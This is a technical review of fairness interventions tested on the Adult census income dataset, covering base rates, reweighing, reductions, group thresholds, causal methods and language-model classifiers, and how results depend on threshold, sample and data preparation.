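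Besse and colleagues then trained four models on Adult: a logistic regression, a decision tree, a neural network, and a gradient boosting model, which combines many small trees. Averaged over ten divisions of the data, all four had a lower ratio for sex than the labels they had learned from, which means they widened the gap. For ethnic origin, all but the decision tree did the same.

The usual cut-off of 0.5 helps to explain this. If a hundred women each have a 30 percent chance of a high income, about thirty will have one, but the model predicts a low income for all hundred because each woman's chance is below 0.5. High-earning women are more likely than high-earning men to have a predicted chance below the cut-off, so a larger share of them are wrongly predicted to have low incomes. The error rates in the experiment fit this account. Every model was better at identifying low earners than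 high earners, and the difference was larger among women.

Besse and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 16,192 men, the same as the number of women in Adult. The results hardly changed, so the shortage of women is not the cause. Having equal numbers of men and women does not help if their base rates stay as far apart as before.

### Why accuracy misleads

A rule that predicts a low income for everybody is right about 76 percent of the people in Adult. It satisfies demographic parity, because it predicts a high income for 0 percent of men and 0 percent of women, and equalized odds, because its true and false positive rates are zero for both groups. Its disparate impact ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so some programs will return an error or a blank. The rule identifies no high earners, yet a table that lists only accuracy and a fairness gap would make it look like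 a decent method.

The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between groups. The $50,000 threshold was high for 1994. Ding and colleagues place it at the 76th percentile of individual incomes in the United States, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Almost any model will therefore be right about most women and most Black people just by predicting a low income. In their test, an ordinary logistic regression was right 85 percent of the time overall, but 92.7 percent for women and 91.4 percent for Black people. They call this pattern atypical, since models often do worse on groups that have faced discrimination.

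The table below compares these results with the rule that always predicts a low income. The figure for men is an approximation derived from the other two.

| Group | Always "low income" | Logistic regression | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76.1% | 85% | 37% |
| Men | 69.6% | about 81% | about 38% |
| Women | 89.1% | 92.7% | 33% |
| Black people | 87.9% | 91.4% | 29% |

The last column reverses the order. The model is most accurate for women and Black people, but it improves on the trivial rule least for them. (Fabris and colleagues say that the trivial rule is 93 percent accurate for Black people. The labels give 88 percent, which also agrees with the percentile in Ding and colleagues.)

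A useful report would therefore give each group's true and false positive rates next to its accuracy, and include the trivial rule as one of the methods.

### Whether the gap is unfair

The 19.5-point gap describes the labels but does not explain why men and women differ. Admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, show why the reason matters. In a dataset of 4,526 applicants, the university admitted 45.5 percent of the men and 30.4 percent of the women. The gap arose because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Many people would not call that discrimination by the university, though it leaves open why women and men chose different departments.

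Men in Adult's training file averaged 42 hours of work a week and women 36, and people who work longer tend to earn more. The CDEI tutorial, which imagines a company looking for customers for a premium credit card, treats hours as a "legitimate risk factor". It compares men and women who work similar hours and accepts any gap that comes from the difference in hours. It says this may be the wrong choice, since women may work fewer hours because of pressure to stay at home and raise children.

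*D-BIAS* (2022) takes the opposite position on whether the gender gap explained by hours should remain. It presents a tool that draws a graph of causes and effects, lets the user weaken or delete links, and generates new data to match. In the demonstration on Adult, the researchers accepted the link from hours to income but not the links from gender to hours and from gender to type of employer.

Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, show that choosing a fairness formula often involves judging which effects of the protected attribute are acceptable. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute affects it in a way that people consider acceptable. In their simple examples, treating no variable as resolving leads to demographic parity, while treating the true label as resolving leads to equalized odds. Whether a variable is resolving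 depends on the setting. Physical strength might be a fair reason to prefer men for a heavy job, but not for places on a training programme for athletes.

The most detailed attempts to separate fair from unfair causes in Adult use causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, assumed a graph in which sex influences marital status, education, a group of job variables (occupation, hours and type of employer) and income. Marital status in turn influences education, the job variables and income. They classed the direct arrow from sex to income as unfair, along with every path from sex to income through marital status. They allowed the other paths, so a woman who earns less because of her occupation counts as unfairly treated only if her marital status influenced her occupation.

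With this graph, they estimated that a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if she were male and had the marital status she would have had as a man. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the raw data, men's odds are 3.56 times women's. They then trained a model constrained to keep this estimated effect between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect. Accuracy fell from 82 to 72 percent, which is worse than predicting a low income for everybody.

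The loss was large because the constrained model could not use most of what Adult records about a person. A woman's marital status, education and job all carry part of the effect that Nabi and Shpitser wanted to remove, so they averaged over the possible values of these variables instead of using her own. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, thought this discarded useful information. They kept essentially the same graph and unfair paths, but tried to correct each woman's values and keep the rest of the information. Their method estimates hidden variables that represent what is particular to her, then recalculates her marital status, and all the variables it affects, as if she were a man.

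This recovered much of the accuracy for a while. The corrected predictions were 80.2 percent accurate after 8,000 training steps and 79.4 percent accurate after 15,000. By 20,000 steps, accuracy had fallen to 74.0 percent, which Chiappa and Gillam compare to a dummy classifier. Accuracy was 81.7 percent after 5,000 steps, but that figure is misleading because the correction had not worked: the hidden variable for marital status still differed greatly between men and women. They warn that whenever the assumed model does not match the data, the hidden variables can absorb the influence of sex that the method is supposed to remove.

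Even a successful correction may not help anyone. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) applied Chiappa's method to Adult with the same unfair paths and found that it lowered the rate of positive predictions compared with an unconstrained model.

All these results depend on the graph, and other researchers have drawn different ones. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) combined a search algorithm with the researchers' knowledge to produce a small graph in which only occupation and income have causes. Its main explanation for the income gap is that men and women with the same education have different occupations, a path that Nabi and Shpitser mostly left alone. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) built partly artificial data on Adult's columns, and the researchers added direct arrows from sex and race to income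 to imitate unfairness. This is a reasonable way to check whether a method finds known arrows, but it cannot show that those arrows exist in the real data.

The arrow from sex to marital status is especially doubtful. In the training file, 61 percent of the men are husbands and only 15 percent of the women are wives. The actual marriage rates of men and women in 1994 did not differ fourfold, so most of the difference probably comes from the wives missing from Adult. The arrow from marital status to income is also doubtful, since the label may record a couple's joint income. If so, a good part of the "unfair" effect of 3.16 comes from tax records and Becker's filter, which neither Nabi and Shpitser nor Chiappa and Gillam included in their graphs.

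## Applying a fairness intervention and comparing methods

Deleting the sex column, the simplest way to keep a model from using sex, changes almost nothing on Adult. When Besse and colleagues deleted it and trained a logistic regression, a decision tree and a gradient boosting model, neither accuracy nor the disparate impact ratio changed much. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) report that a decision tree trained with the sex column predicted a high income for women 16.48 percentage points less often than for men. Without the column, the gap was 16.65 points.

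### Why deleting the sex column fails

Marital status, one of several other columns that reveal a person's sex, probably explains much of Besse and colleagues' result. The relationship column reveals sex most directly, since its values include "husband" and "wife", but they had removed it too, so it cannot explain the result. The 14,761 husbands and wives in the training file are 89 percent men and account for about 85 percent of the positive labels. A model that learns to predict high incomes for married people will therefore predict them mostly for men, even if it is trained without the sex column.

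Deleting the columns that reveal sex, along with the sex column itself, narrows the gap but lowers accuracy. Kamiran and Calders removed sex, then the column most closely correlated with it, then the next, and so on. Almost all the other methods they tried gave a better combination of gap and accuracy. Deletion works better on some other data, such as the Dutch census table, where removing the sex column alone cut the gap from 34.91 to 17.92 points.

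*GridSearch with Census Data*, a tutorial for the Fairlearn software package, shows that deleting sex from the data doesn't remove the gap between men and women in a model's predictions. The tutorial treats the income label as if it recorded whether a person repaid a loan. A logistic regression trained without the sex column still recommends loans for men at three times the rate for women.

The failure also affects a common legal test, which compares paired applications that differ only in a protected attribute. French courts have accepted such evidence since 2006. Besse and colleagues imitated the test on Adult by switching each person's recorded sex and changing nothing else. It detected no discrimination, although the same models had widened the gap between men and women. They then built a model that makes two predictions for each person, one as a man and one as a woman, and returns the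 more favorable one. This model passes the test by design, but the gap hardly changed.

### Changing the training data

Reweighing leaves every row as it is but makes some rows count for more during training. Kamiran and Calders give a person of sex s with label y the weight

w(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y).

People with a given sex and income level are weighted by the share they would make up if sex and income were unrelated, divided by their actual share. In Adult, 33.2 percent of people are women and 23.9 percent have high incomes, so high-earning women would make up 7.9 percent if the two were unrelated. They actually make up 3.6 percent, so each gets a weight of 2.19.

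| Group | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning women | 1,769 | 2.19 | 3,874 |
| Low-earning women | 14,423 | 0.85 | 12,318 |
| High-earning men | 9,918 | 0.79 | 7,813 |
| Low-earning men | 22,732 | 1.09 | 24,837 |

The weighted counts still add up to 16,192 women and 32,650 men, but both groups now have the same positive rate of 23.9 percent (3,874 women and 7,813 men). During training, a mistake about a high-earning woman counts almost three times as much as a mistake about a high-earning man.

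Equal rates of high income for men and women in the weighted training data do not guarantee equal predictions. The weights remove the association between sex and income, but men in Adult are still more likely to be married, and a model can use marital status. In the paper's experiments on Adult, reweighing kept accuracy high, but two more intrusive methods balanced accuracy against the gap in predictions between men and women better.

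Massaging changes labels in the training data. A first model ranks everyone by their chance of a high income. The researcher then relabels the highest-ranked low-earning women as high earners, and an equal number of the lowest-ranked high-earning men as low earners, until the same share of each sex is labelled high-earning. On the full dataset this would take about 2,106 changes in each direction. Preferential sampling instead copies and deletes rows close to the model's cut-off. With a decision tree that could also use sex when predicting, it reduced the gap between men and women from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05 to 84.3 percent. Kamiran and Calders altered only the training rows and tested every model on untouched data, and anyone who repeats the experiment should do the same.

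The result also depends on the learning program, because changes to the training data have more effect on programs that react strongly to individual rows, such as decision trees. Kamiran and Calders tested this by massaging the labels and then predicting each person's income from between 1 and 19 nearest neighbours. With more neighbours, each changed label mattered less, and both accuracy and the gap rose.

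*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes Correlation Tuning, which changes the sex column in the training data. The method relabels randomly chosen high-earning men as women until sex and income are no longer correlated. By the paper's formula, the method would relabel about 2,768 of Adult's 9,918 high-earning men. A second version searches for the number of changes that gives the best mix of accuracy and fairness scores.

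Learned fair representations, the 2013 method that made Adult popular, replaces all the features with learned ones. The user must choose how much weight to give fairness, accuracy and faithfulness to the original rows. Reweighing is easier to explain because it needs no such settings and the features keep their meaning.

### Putting a price on the gap during training

In 2018, Agarwal and co-authors published a method known as the reductions approach. It turns a fairness condition into a series of ordinary training problems, which any learning program that accepts weights can solve. For demographic parity, a simplified version puts a price λ on the gap and looks for the model that minimises

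error rate + λ × (share of men predicted positive − share of women predicted positive).

Each positive prediction widens the gap slightly if the person is a man and narrows it if the person is a woman. One prediction changes the women's share about twice as much as the men's, because Adult has about half as many women as men. If an ordinary mistake adds 1 to the loss, a positive prediction for a man adds about 1.5 × λ, and one for a woman subtracts about 3 × λ. Combining these amounts with the loss from mistakes gives each row a new weight and sometimes a new label.

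| Group | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning women | High, weight 1 | High, weight 1.60 | High, weight 2.21 |
| High-earning men | High, weight 1 | High, weight 0.70 | High, weight 0.40 |
| Low-earning women | Low, weight 1 | Low, weight 0.40 | High, weight 0.21 |
| Low-earning men | Low, weight 1 | Low, weight 1.30 | Low, weight 1.60 |

At λ = 0.4, the discount for predicting a high income for a woman is 1.21, which is more than the penalty for a mistake. Predicting a high income now lowers the total penalty even for a low-earning woman, so the method trains the model as if she were a high earner but gives her example a small weight.

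Fairlearn's tutorial creates 31 such problems and trains a logistic regression on each. It then discards any model that has a higher error than another model whose gap is no larger. The remaining models form a Pareto front, where choosing a model with a smaller gap means accepting more errors. The user chooses one of them. Agarwal and co-authors' full method adjusts the penalty on the gap step by step instead of trying a fixed list of values. Both versions require data on people's sex during training, but not to make predictions.

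### Separate cut-offs for men and women

A researcher can also leave the trained model alone and change how its scores become predictions. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the best-known method of this kind in 2016. In its simplest form, each group gets its own cut-off, chosen so that a fairness condition such as equal opportunity holds. This needs no retraining, but it requires knowing each person's sex at the time of prediction. The example below uses six invented people.

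| Person | Score | True income | 0.5 for everyone | 0.4 for women | 0.6 for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.80 | High | High | High | High |
| Ben | 0.55 | High | High | High | Low |
| Carl | 0.45 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Emma | 0.70 | High | High | High | High |
| Fay | 0.45 | High | Low | High | Low |
| Grace | 0.42 | Low | Low | High | Low |

With a single cut-off of 0.5, the model identifies both high-earning men but only one of the two high-earning women. Lowering the women's cut-off to 0.4 closes this gap. Fay correctly gains a positive prediction, Grace gains one by mistake, and no man loses one. Raising the men's cut-off to 0.6 also satisfies equal opportunity, because the model then misses half of the high earners in each group, but Ben loses his positive prediction and no woman gains one. A paper that reports only the gap would make the two solutions look equally good.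 When the number of positive predictions is fixed, as with a limited number of jobs, one person can gain only if another loses.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy, because a single cut-off determines a group's true and false positive rates together. With a cut-off of 0.4 for women, the model wrongly predicts a high income for Grace but not for Carl, so the false positive rates differ. Hardt and co-authors address this by making a few people's predictions depend on a random draw.

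Besse and colleagues kept the cut-off for men in Adult at 0.5 and lowered the cut-off for women until the disparate impact ratio in the training data was close to 0.8. The ratio in the test data rose to about the same level and accuracy fell moderately, but false positives among women clearly increased because few women in the dataset have high incomes. If a model predicts high incomes for 25 percent of men, a ratio of 0.8 requires the same prediction for 20 percent of women, or 3,238 people. Only 1,769 women have the positive label, so at least 45 percent of these predictions must be wrong. Besse and colleagues warn that false positives are usually the most harmful errors for whoever has to act on the predictions. They also tried training a separate model for each sex, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

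Carl and Grace illustrate the main objection to separate cut-offs. Both have low incomes and Carl has the higher score, but only Grace gets a positive prediction, because of her sex. Besse and colleagues note that people may judge the procedure unfair, and Kamiran and Calders ruled it out for their own methods because it uses sex to make predictions. Separate cut-offs also raise a legal question for lenders.

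One reply is that a single cut-off also treats similar people differently. Ben and Fay both have high incomes, but a cut-off of 0.5 identifies only Ben. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) sets out the principle behind each position. Those who want a score to mean the same thing for every group think people with the same risk should get the same decision, while those who want equal error rates think people with the same outcome should. They therefore disagree about which people count as alike. The objection has a practical advantage, because nobody knows the outcome when making the decision.

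Another reply is that methods that change the training data also treat men and women differently, but do so before the model is trained. Reweighing gives them different weights, and Correlation Tuning records men as women. Anyone who accepts these methods but rejects separate cut-offs needs a reason for the distinction. The best available reason is that, with these methods, the finished model still gives identical predictions for two people with identical features.

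### Whether a small loss of accuracy is cheap

Papers on fairness interventions often describe the loss in accuracy as small. Fairlearn's tutorial, for example, states that users can reduce the disparity substantially with only a small loss in accuracy. Such claims need checking on Adult, because three quarters of the people have the negative label and only 3.6 percent are high-earning women. Going from identifying none of these women to identifying all of them would raise a model's accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

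The loss of accuracy is better judged against a rule that predicts a low income for everybody, which is right about 76 percent of the time. Before the intervention, the decision tree that Kamiran and Calders combined with preferential sampling was about ten points more accurate than this rule. It lost 1.75 points, more than a sixth of that advantage. Reducing the gap from 16 points to 3 may well justify the loss, but the loss is not negligible.

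Xiao and colleagues report an even smaller loss of accuracy, from 82 to 81 percent, using the optimised version of Correlation Tuning with logistic regression on Adult. The share of high-earning women that the model identified doubled from 18 to 36 percent, but the share of high-earning men fell. The true positive rate was initially 27 points higher for men than for women, so the model identified about 45 percent of high-earning men. Afterwards the gap was only 2 points, which puts the men's rate at roughly 36 percent. Applied to the whole dataset, these rates mean that the model identified about 320 more high-earning women and about 900 fewer high-earning men. The share of all high earners that it found fell from about 41 to 36 percent.

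Closing the first part of a gap usually reduces accuracy the least. Kamiran and Calders explain that a method can begin with the people whose scores lie closest to the cut-off, where the model is least certain. Later changes affect people about whom it was more certain. A perfect classifier has no uncertain cases, so every change to its predictions would add an error. To reach demographic parity on Adult, it would have to misclassify at least 3,150 people, or 6.4 percent of the dataset.

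### How the methods compare

In theory, separate cut-offs for men and women should be hard to beat. Kamiran and Calders treat them as an upper limit for their own methods, since a model that cannot use sex when predicting has less information. They tested separate cut-offs on Adult with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and naive Bayes. Choosing cut-offs on the scores worked considerably better than randomly changing finished predictions within each group.

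Ding and colleagues compared the three kinds of intervention on IPUMS Adult, their reconstruction of the dataset. They paired gradient boosting in turn with learned fair representations, the reductions approach, and the adjustment by Hardt and co-authors, aiming for demographic parity each time. The accuracy each method lost depended on the income threshold.

Li and colleagues give the most detailed recent figures for Adult. They removed rows with missing values, split the rest at random three times, and averaged the results over four models: logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. The table shows their results for sex, with both gaps in percentage points.

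| Method | What it does | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| FairMask | Replaces recorded sex with an estimate | 84.9% | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| MirrorFair | Adds a model trained with the sexes switched | 84.7% | 13.0 | 4.3 |
| Correlation Tuning | Changes the recorded sex of some people | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 |
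| LTDD | Removes parts of features linked to sex | 84.4% | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| MAAT | Combines an accurate model with a fair one | 84.4% | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial training | Penalises predictions that reveal sex | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| Equalized odds adjustment | Changes predictions to match error rates | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Reject option | Changes predictions near the cut-off | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 |

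No method is best in every column. The two that came closest to demographic parity, adversarial training and the reject option, made the equal opportunity gap larger than it was without any intervention. Li and colleagues report the size of each gap but not its direction, though the equal opportunity gap has probably reversed and now favors women. Far fewer women than men have high incomes, so a model that predicts high incomes equally often for both will tend to correctly identify a larger share of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men.

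The accuracy and recall figures together imply that the reject option identified about 79 percent of high earners and wrongly predicted a high income for about 23 percent of low earners, compared with 61 and 7 percent for ordinary training. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake matters more. By accuracy alone, the reject option looks almost useless, since the trivial rule scores 75.2 percent on the same rows.

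The equalized odds adjustment lost more accuracy than most of the other methods. It changed final predictions rather than setting cut-offs on the scores, so it could not target the uncertain cases. Although the result seems to contradict the theory, it is therefore weak evidence about separate cut-offs.

Small differences in the table are not a good reason to prefer one method over another. A test set of this size contains at most about 350 high-earning women, so chance can easily move their true positive rate by two or three percentage points in a single split. According to Besse and colleagues, Friedler and co-authors pointed out in a 2018 comparison of interventions that the disparate impact ratio can vary strongly between subsamples of the same data.

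### Language models as an alternative

To compare language models with conventional methods, Li and colleagues turned each row into a sentence, showed GPT-4o-mini 16 solved examples, and asked it to predict the next person's income. They tested eight interventions, each a different way of choosing or altering the examples. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, these interventions averaged 78.5 percent accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 15.4 points, compared with 83.4 percent and 10.8 points for the conventional methods. The overall result was the same with four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though newer models have since overtaken all of these.

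Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, and Li and colleagues attributed much of the difference to those studies' balanced test sets, which had equal numbers of men and women and of high and low earners in each group. Balancing removes the difference in base rates, which causes much of the demographic parity gap on Adult. When they switched from balanced to random samples of 512 people, the average demographic parity gap between men and women rose from 7.4 to 16.2 points. The equal opportunity gap between men and women, which does not depend on base rates, barely changed. The equal opportunity gap for race nearly doubled, but a random sample of 512 contains only about 11 high-earning non-white people, so that increase may be noise.

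Training the language model on all the rows, instead of showing it 16, greatly improved its results. On Adult, GPT-4o-mini combined with FairMask reached 86.7 percent accuracy, with a demographic parity gap of 13.3 points and an equal opportunity gap of 1.6 points. These results are better than those for Correlation Tuning in the table above. Across all six of the study's tasks, however, trained language models were not significantly fairer than conventional methods, and each run cost about $8 and took about an hour. The study also did not include gradient boosting among the conventional methods, although it was the most accurate model in Besse and colleagues' tests on Adult.

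A small demographic parity gap can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini, one of the trained language models, had a gap of only 1.7 points and an accuracy of 78.7 percent when combined with LTDD. But its recall implies that it identified only about 15 percent of high earners. The gap was small because the model predicted a low income for nearly everyone, whether male or female.

### Moving unfairness from one measure to another

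Elzayn and Goldin offer a general explanation for why methods that improve one measure so often worsen another. Their result applies to scores that are calibrated overall: among people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30 percent really have high incomes. Such a score can still be unfair in two ways. Women and men with the same score may have different chances of a high income, which is miscalibration. Women and men with the same income may receive different scores on average, which is imbalance. With suitable weights for the size and mix of the groups,

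imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (women's share of high earners − women's share of low earners).

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the label, which is 1 or 0. In Adult, women are 15.1 percent of high earners and 38.8 percent of low earners, so the last bracket is −0.237. A score with a mean squared error of 0.10 therefore has a total of about −0.024. Because the total is negative, women on balance get lower scores than men with the same income, or have lower incomes than men with the same score.

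The bracketed term depends only on the data, so an intervention cannot change it. If the mean squared error stays the same, reducing imbalance must increase miscalibration by the same amount. If the error grows, their total grows too. The extreme case is to give everybody a score of 0.239, which has a mean squared error of 0.182 and a total of −0.043. This removes all imbalance, but the same score then corresponds to a 30 percent chance of a high income among men and 11 percent among women.

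Elzayn and Goldin checked this on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a bank marketing dataset. They tested the reductions approach, reweighing and several adjustments after training, and recalibrated the scores. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and also to lower accuracy and so increase the total. As the researchers increased a penalty for imbalance in a logistic regression, imbalance fell while miscalibration and the total rose.

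The total is a net figure, so unfairness to women at one point can cancel unfairness to men at another. It does not include demographic parity. Someone who cares only about equal opportunity can reasonably accept more miscalibration to achieve it, provided they measure the miscalibration. On Adult, that means checking what share of the women and of the men at each score actually have high incomes, before and after the intervention.

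## Checking whether a result depends on Adult's threshold, sample or preparation

When a method narrows the gap between men and women on Adult, it does so at one income threshold, for one national sample from 1994, and with one way of preparing the rows. A researcher can change each of these and check whether the result still holds.

### Moving the income threshold

Only about one in nine women, and a slightly larger share of Black people, earned above $50,000 in 1994. Ding and colleagues tested how much this high threshold affects results. IPUMS Adult keeps incomes in dollars, so they could repeat their comparison of learned fair representations, the reductions approach and Hardt and co-authors' adjustment at thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. They also ran the experiment for equal opportunity instead of demographic parity, leaving out learned fair representations because that method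 isn't designed for equal opportunity.

Fairness methods reduced accuracy much more with an income threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000, whichever of the two fairness conditions they aimed for. The median income was about $26,000, so the official $50,000 threshold makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it would be in the middle of the income distribution.

A short calculation suggests why. At a very low threshold almost everyone has the positive label, and at a very high one almost nobody does, so the gap between men and women must be small at both ends and larger somewhere between. To equalise prediction rates with the fewest errors, an otherwise perfect classifier must misclassify a share of people equal to the gap multiplied by women's share of the rows. At $50,000 that share is the 6.4 percent calculated earlier. If 65 percent of men and 35 percent of women were above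 some lower threshold, it would be about 10 percent.

The conflict between fairness conditions also depended on the threshold. When the reductions approach enforced demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose. Two researchers who tested the same method, one at $20,000 and the other at $60,000, could therefore correctly report different levels of conflict between the two conditions.

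At high thresholds, few people had the positive label, so the confidence intervals for equal opportunity became very wide and the methods were hard to compare. Adult's own threshold is towards the high end of the range.

Ding and colleagues chose the settings for learned fair representations at the $50,000 threshold and kept them at every other threshold, so some of that method's changes in performance may come from poor tuning. That doesn't explain the results for the other two methods, which used default settings throughout.

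The threshold can't be changed in the original Adult files, because they record only whether each person's income is above $50,000. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), a study of how anonymising data affects fairness, uses the reconstructed version. For its newer income data, it sets the threshold at the median by default. The median is a sensible second threshold for any test, because a rule that gives everyone the same answer is then right only half the time.

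### Other states and later years

Adult covers a single year and doesn't record which state each person lives in. To test methods on more varied data, Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS). The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and the law requires people to answer it. A free software package, folktables, provides each task for all fifty states and Puerto Rico in every year from 2014 to 2018, for a total of 255 datasets per task. The table shows the national versions for 2018.

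| Task | What the model predicts | Who is included | Rows | Always the commoner answer | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, worked, income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year earlier | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
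| ACSEmployment | Has a job | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Over 16, employed | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

ACSIncome is meant to replace Adult, but it differs in more than the age of its data. Its label uses each person's own total income, whereas Adult's label seems to record a couple's joint income in many cases. Its relationship column has a single value for husbands and wives, so it doesn't reveal their sex as Adult's does. $50,000 was worth much less in 2018 than in 1994, so about 37 percent of people in ACSIncome have the positive label, compared with 24 percent in Adult. If a method behaves differently on the two datasets, any of these differences could be the reason.

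Results vary widely between states. Ding and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model in each state, applied the same three interventions, and measured the demographic parity gap between white and Black people. Adjusting the predictions to reach parity lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent in some states and by close to 5 percent in others. Learned fair representations reduced the gap by 10 percent in some states and by almost nothing in others. A paper that reports how much accuracy a method loses on Adult gives one value from what may be a similarly wide range.

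Models also transferred badly between states. The researchers trained models in California, Texas, Indiana and New York and tested each one in the 49 other states. Accuracy and the racial gap could each rise or fall. A model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in its training state could violate it in another. This is unsurprising, since the adjustment is fitted to one state's population and the groups' jobs, education and incomes differ from state to state.

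Adult cannot show whether an intervention should be applied to the whole country or to each state separately. With one national model and adjusted predictions, accuracy was 79.2 percent and the racial gap was 0.3 points. With separate models and adjustments for each state, accuracy was 80.2 percent and the gap was −0.6 points. Most of the gain in accuracy came from using separate models, which were also about one point more accurate without any intervention. The choice mattered more for learned fair representations. The national version lowered accuracy from 81.7 to 78.7 percent but the gap only from 17.7 to 16.6 points, while the state versions together had a gap of 14.0 points.

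Results varied less over time than between places. A national model trained on data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, but its racial gap stayed almost constant. The same was true after each of the three interventions, so a model that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still did so in 2018. However, the comparison covers four years of steady economic growth, so it is weak evidence about whether a result from 1994 still holds.

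Ding and colleagues did compare the two periods directly, using gradient boosting without any intervention.

| | IPUMS Adult, 1994 | ACSIncome, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

They conclude that neither more data nor the passage of time reliably reduces such gaps. That is a fair reading, but the table doesn't establish that the gap grew. The 1994 test data included only about 160 Black people with high incomes, so chance could move the gap by about eight percentage points in either direction. The threshold was also less extreme in 2018, and the threshold experiment showed that this affects the gap. The relative difference changed little, with the model's true positive rate for Black people at 80 percent of its rate for white people in 1994 and 78 percent in 2018.

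Their explanation for why more data doesn't help is more convincing than the comparison. IBM reported a tenfold drop in errors for darker-skinned women after it retrained a face recognition system on more diverse photographs. Every photograph has a correct answer that a good enough model could find, but a person's age, schooling and occupation don't determine their income. Even the best possible model will therefore make mistakes in predicting income, and someone has to decide how to divide those mistakes between groups.

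### How far the preparation decides the result

Two studies that use the same dataset may still run different tests on it. Simson and colleagues audited 280 experiments in 142 fairness papers, counting each use of a dataset in a paper as one experiment. Of these, 84 used Adult. In 98 of the 262 experiments that predicted a label, neither the paper nor its code made clear which features the model used, and in another 34 a knowledgeable reader would have had to guess. In 41 it was unclear what the model predicted. The researchers found source code for only 108 of the 280 experiments.

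Simson and colleagues measured the consequences on other datasets. They used COMPAS for their case study of racial categories and Bank Marketing, which records a Portuguese bank's telephone calls to sell deposit accounts, for their case study of preparation. Nine papers had used seven different versions of the Bank Marketing data, even counting only differences in the choice of file, the protected attribute and the division into groups. Simson and colleagues recreated all seven versions, trained 13 models on each, and ranked the models once by predictive performance and once by their equalized odds gap.

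They then compared the rankings from different versions, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.75 for performance but 0.04 for fairness, so knowing which model was fairest in one version gave almost no clue to which was fairest in another. One model came second in one version and second from last in another. Rankings were also unstable when they repeated the exercise with methods designed for fairness.

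A correlation of 0.04 probably overstates the problem for Adult. Some versions used age as the protected attribute and others used marital status or type of job, and the model that is fairest to older people need not also be fairest to single people. Bank Marketing also has a smaller share of positive labels than Adult, which makes true positive rates less certain. Rankings by demographic parity, which uses every row, were steadier.

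Papers on Adult differ in which rows they use, and this can affect their results. Some use 48,842 rows and some 45,222. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which tests interventions on artificial data generated under privacy constraints, lists 47,621. That equals the full training file plus the complete rows of the test file (32,561 + 15,060), so someone seems to have removed rows with missing values from the test file only. If so, people with a weak connection to work are in the training data but largely absent from the test data.

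Researchers can compare the methods on at least two defensible versions of Adult, for instance with and without the incomplete rows. If the methods rank differently, the result depends on how the data was prepared.

### Chance between training runs

Results also vary when the preparation stays the same, because a model depends on which rows happen to be in its training set. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by drawing 101 random samples from the training rows, training a model on each, and comparing their predictions for the same test rows. For each person they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of the models picked at random agree. If B₁ of B models predict the positive label and B₀ predict the negative one, then

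self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1)).

If 101 models split 91 to 10 on a person, the value is 0.82. If they split 51 to 50, it is just under 0.5, and a single model's prediction for that person is as arbitrary as a coin toss.

Nearly a quarter of the people in COMPAS were in that position when the models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. Predictions on Adult were much more consistent, with most people scoring above 0.9, but they were less consistent for men than for women. This difference probably reflects the base rates, since a low income is a safe prediction for most women whatever the training sample.

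Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' predictions by majority vote, and made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. On Adult this left out 28 percent of men and 11 percent of women, and the error rate for everyone else fell from 17 to 8 percent. Dealing with variance this way, without any fairness intervention, left only small differences in error rates between groups on all the datasets they tried except Adult and one other. They concluded that much of the unfairness reported on benchmarks comes from judging a method by one or a few models.

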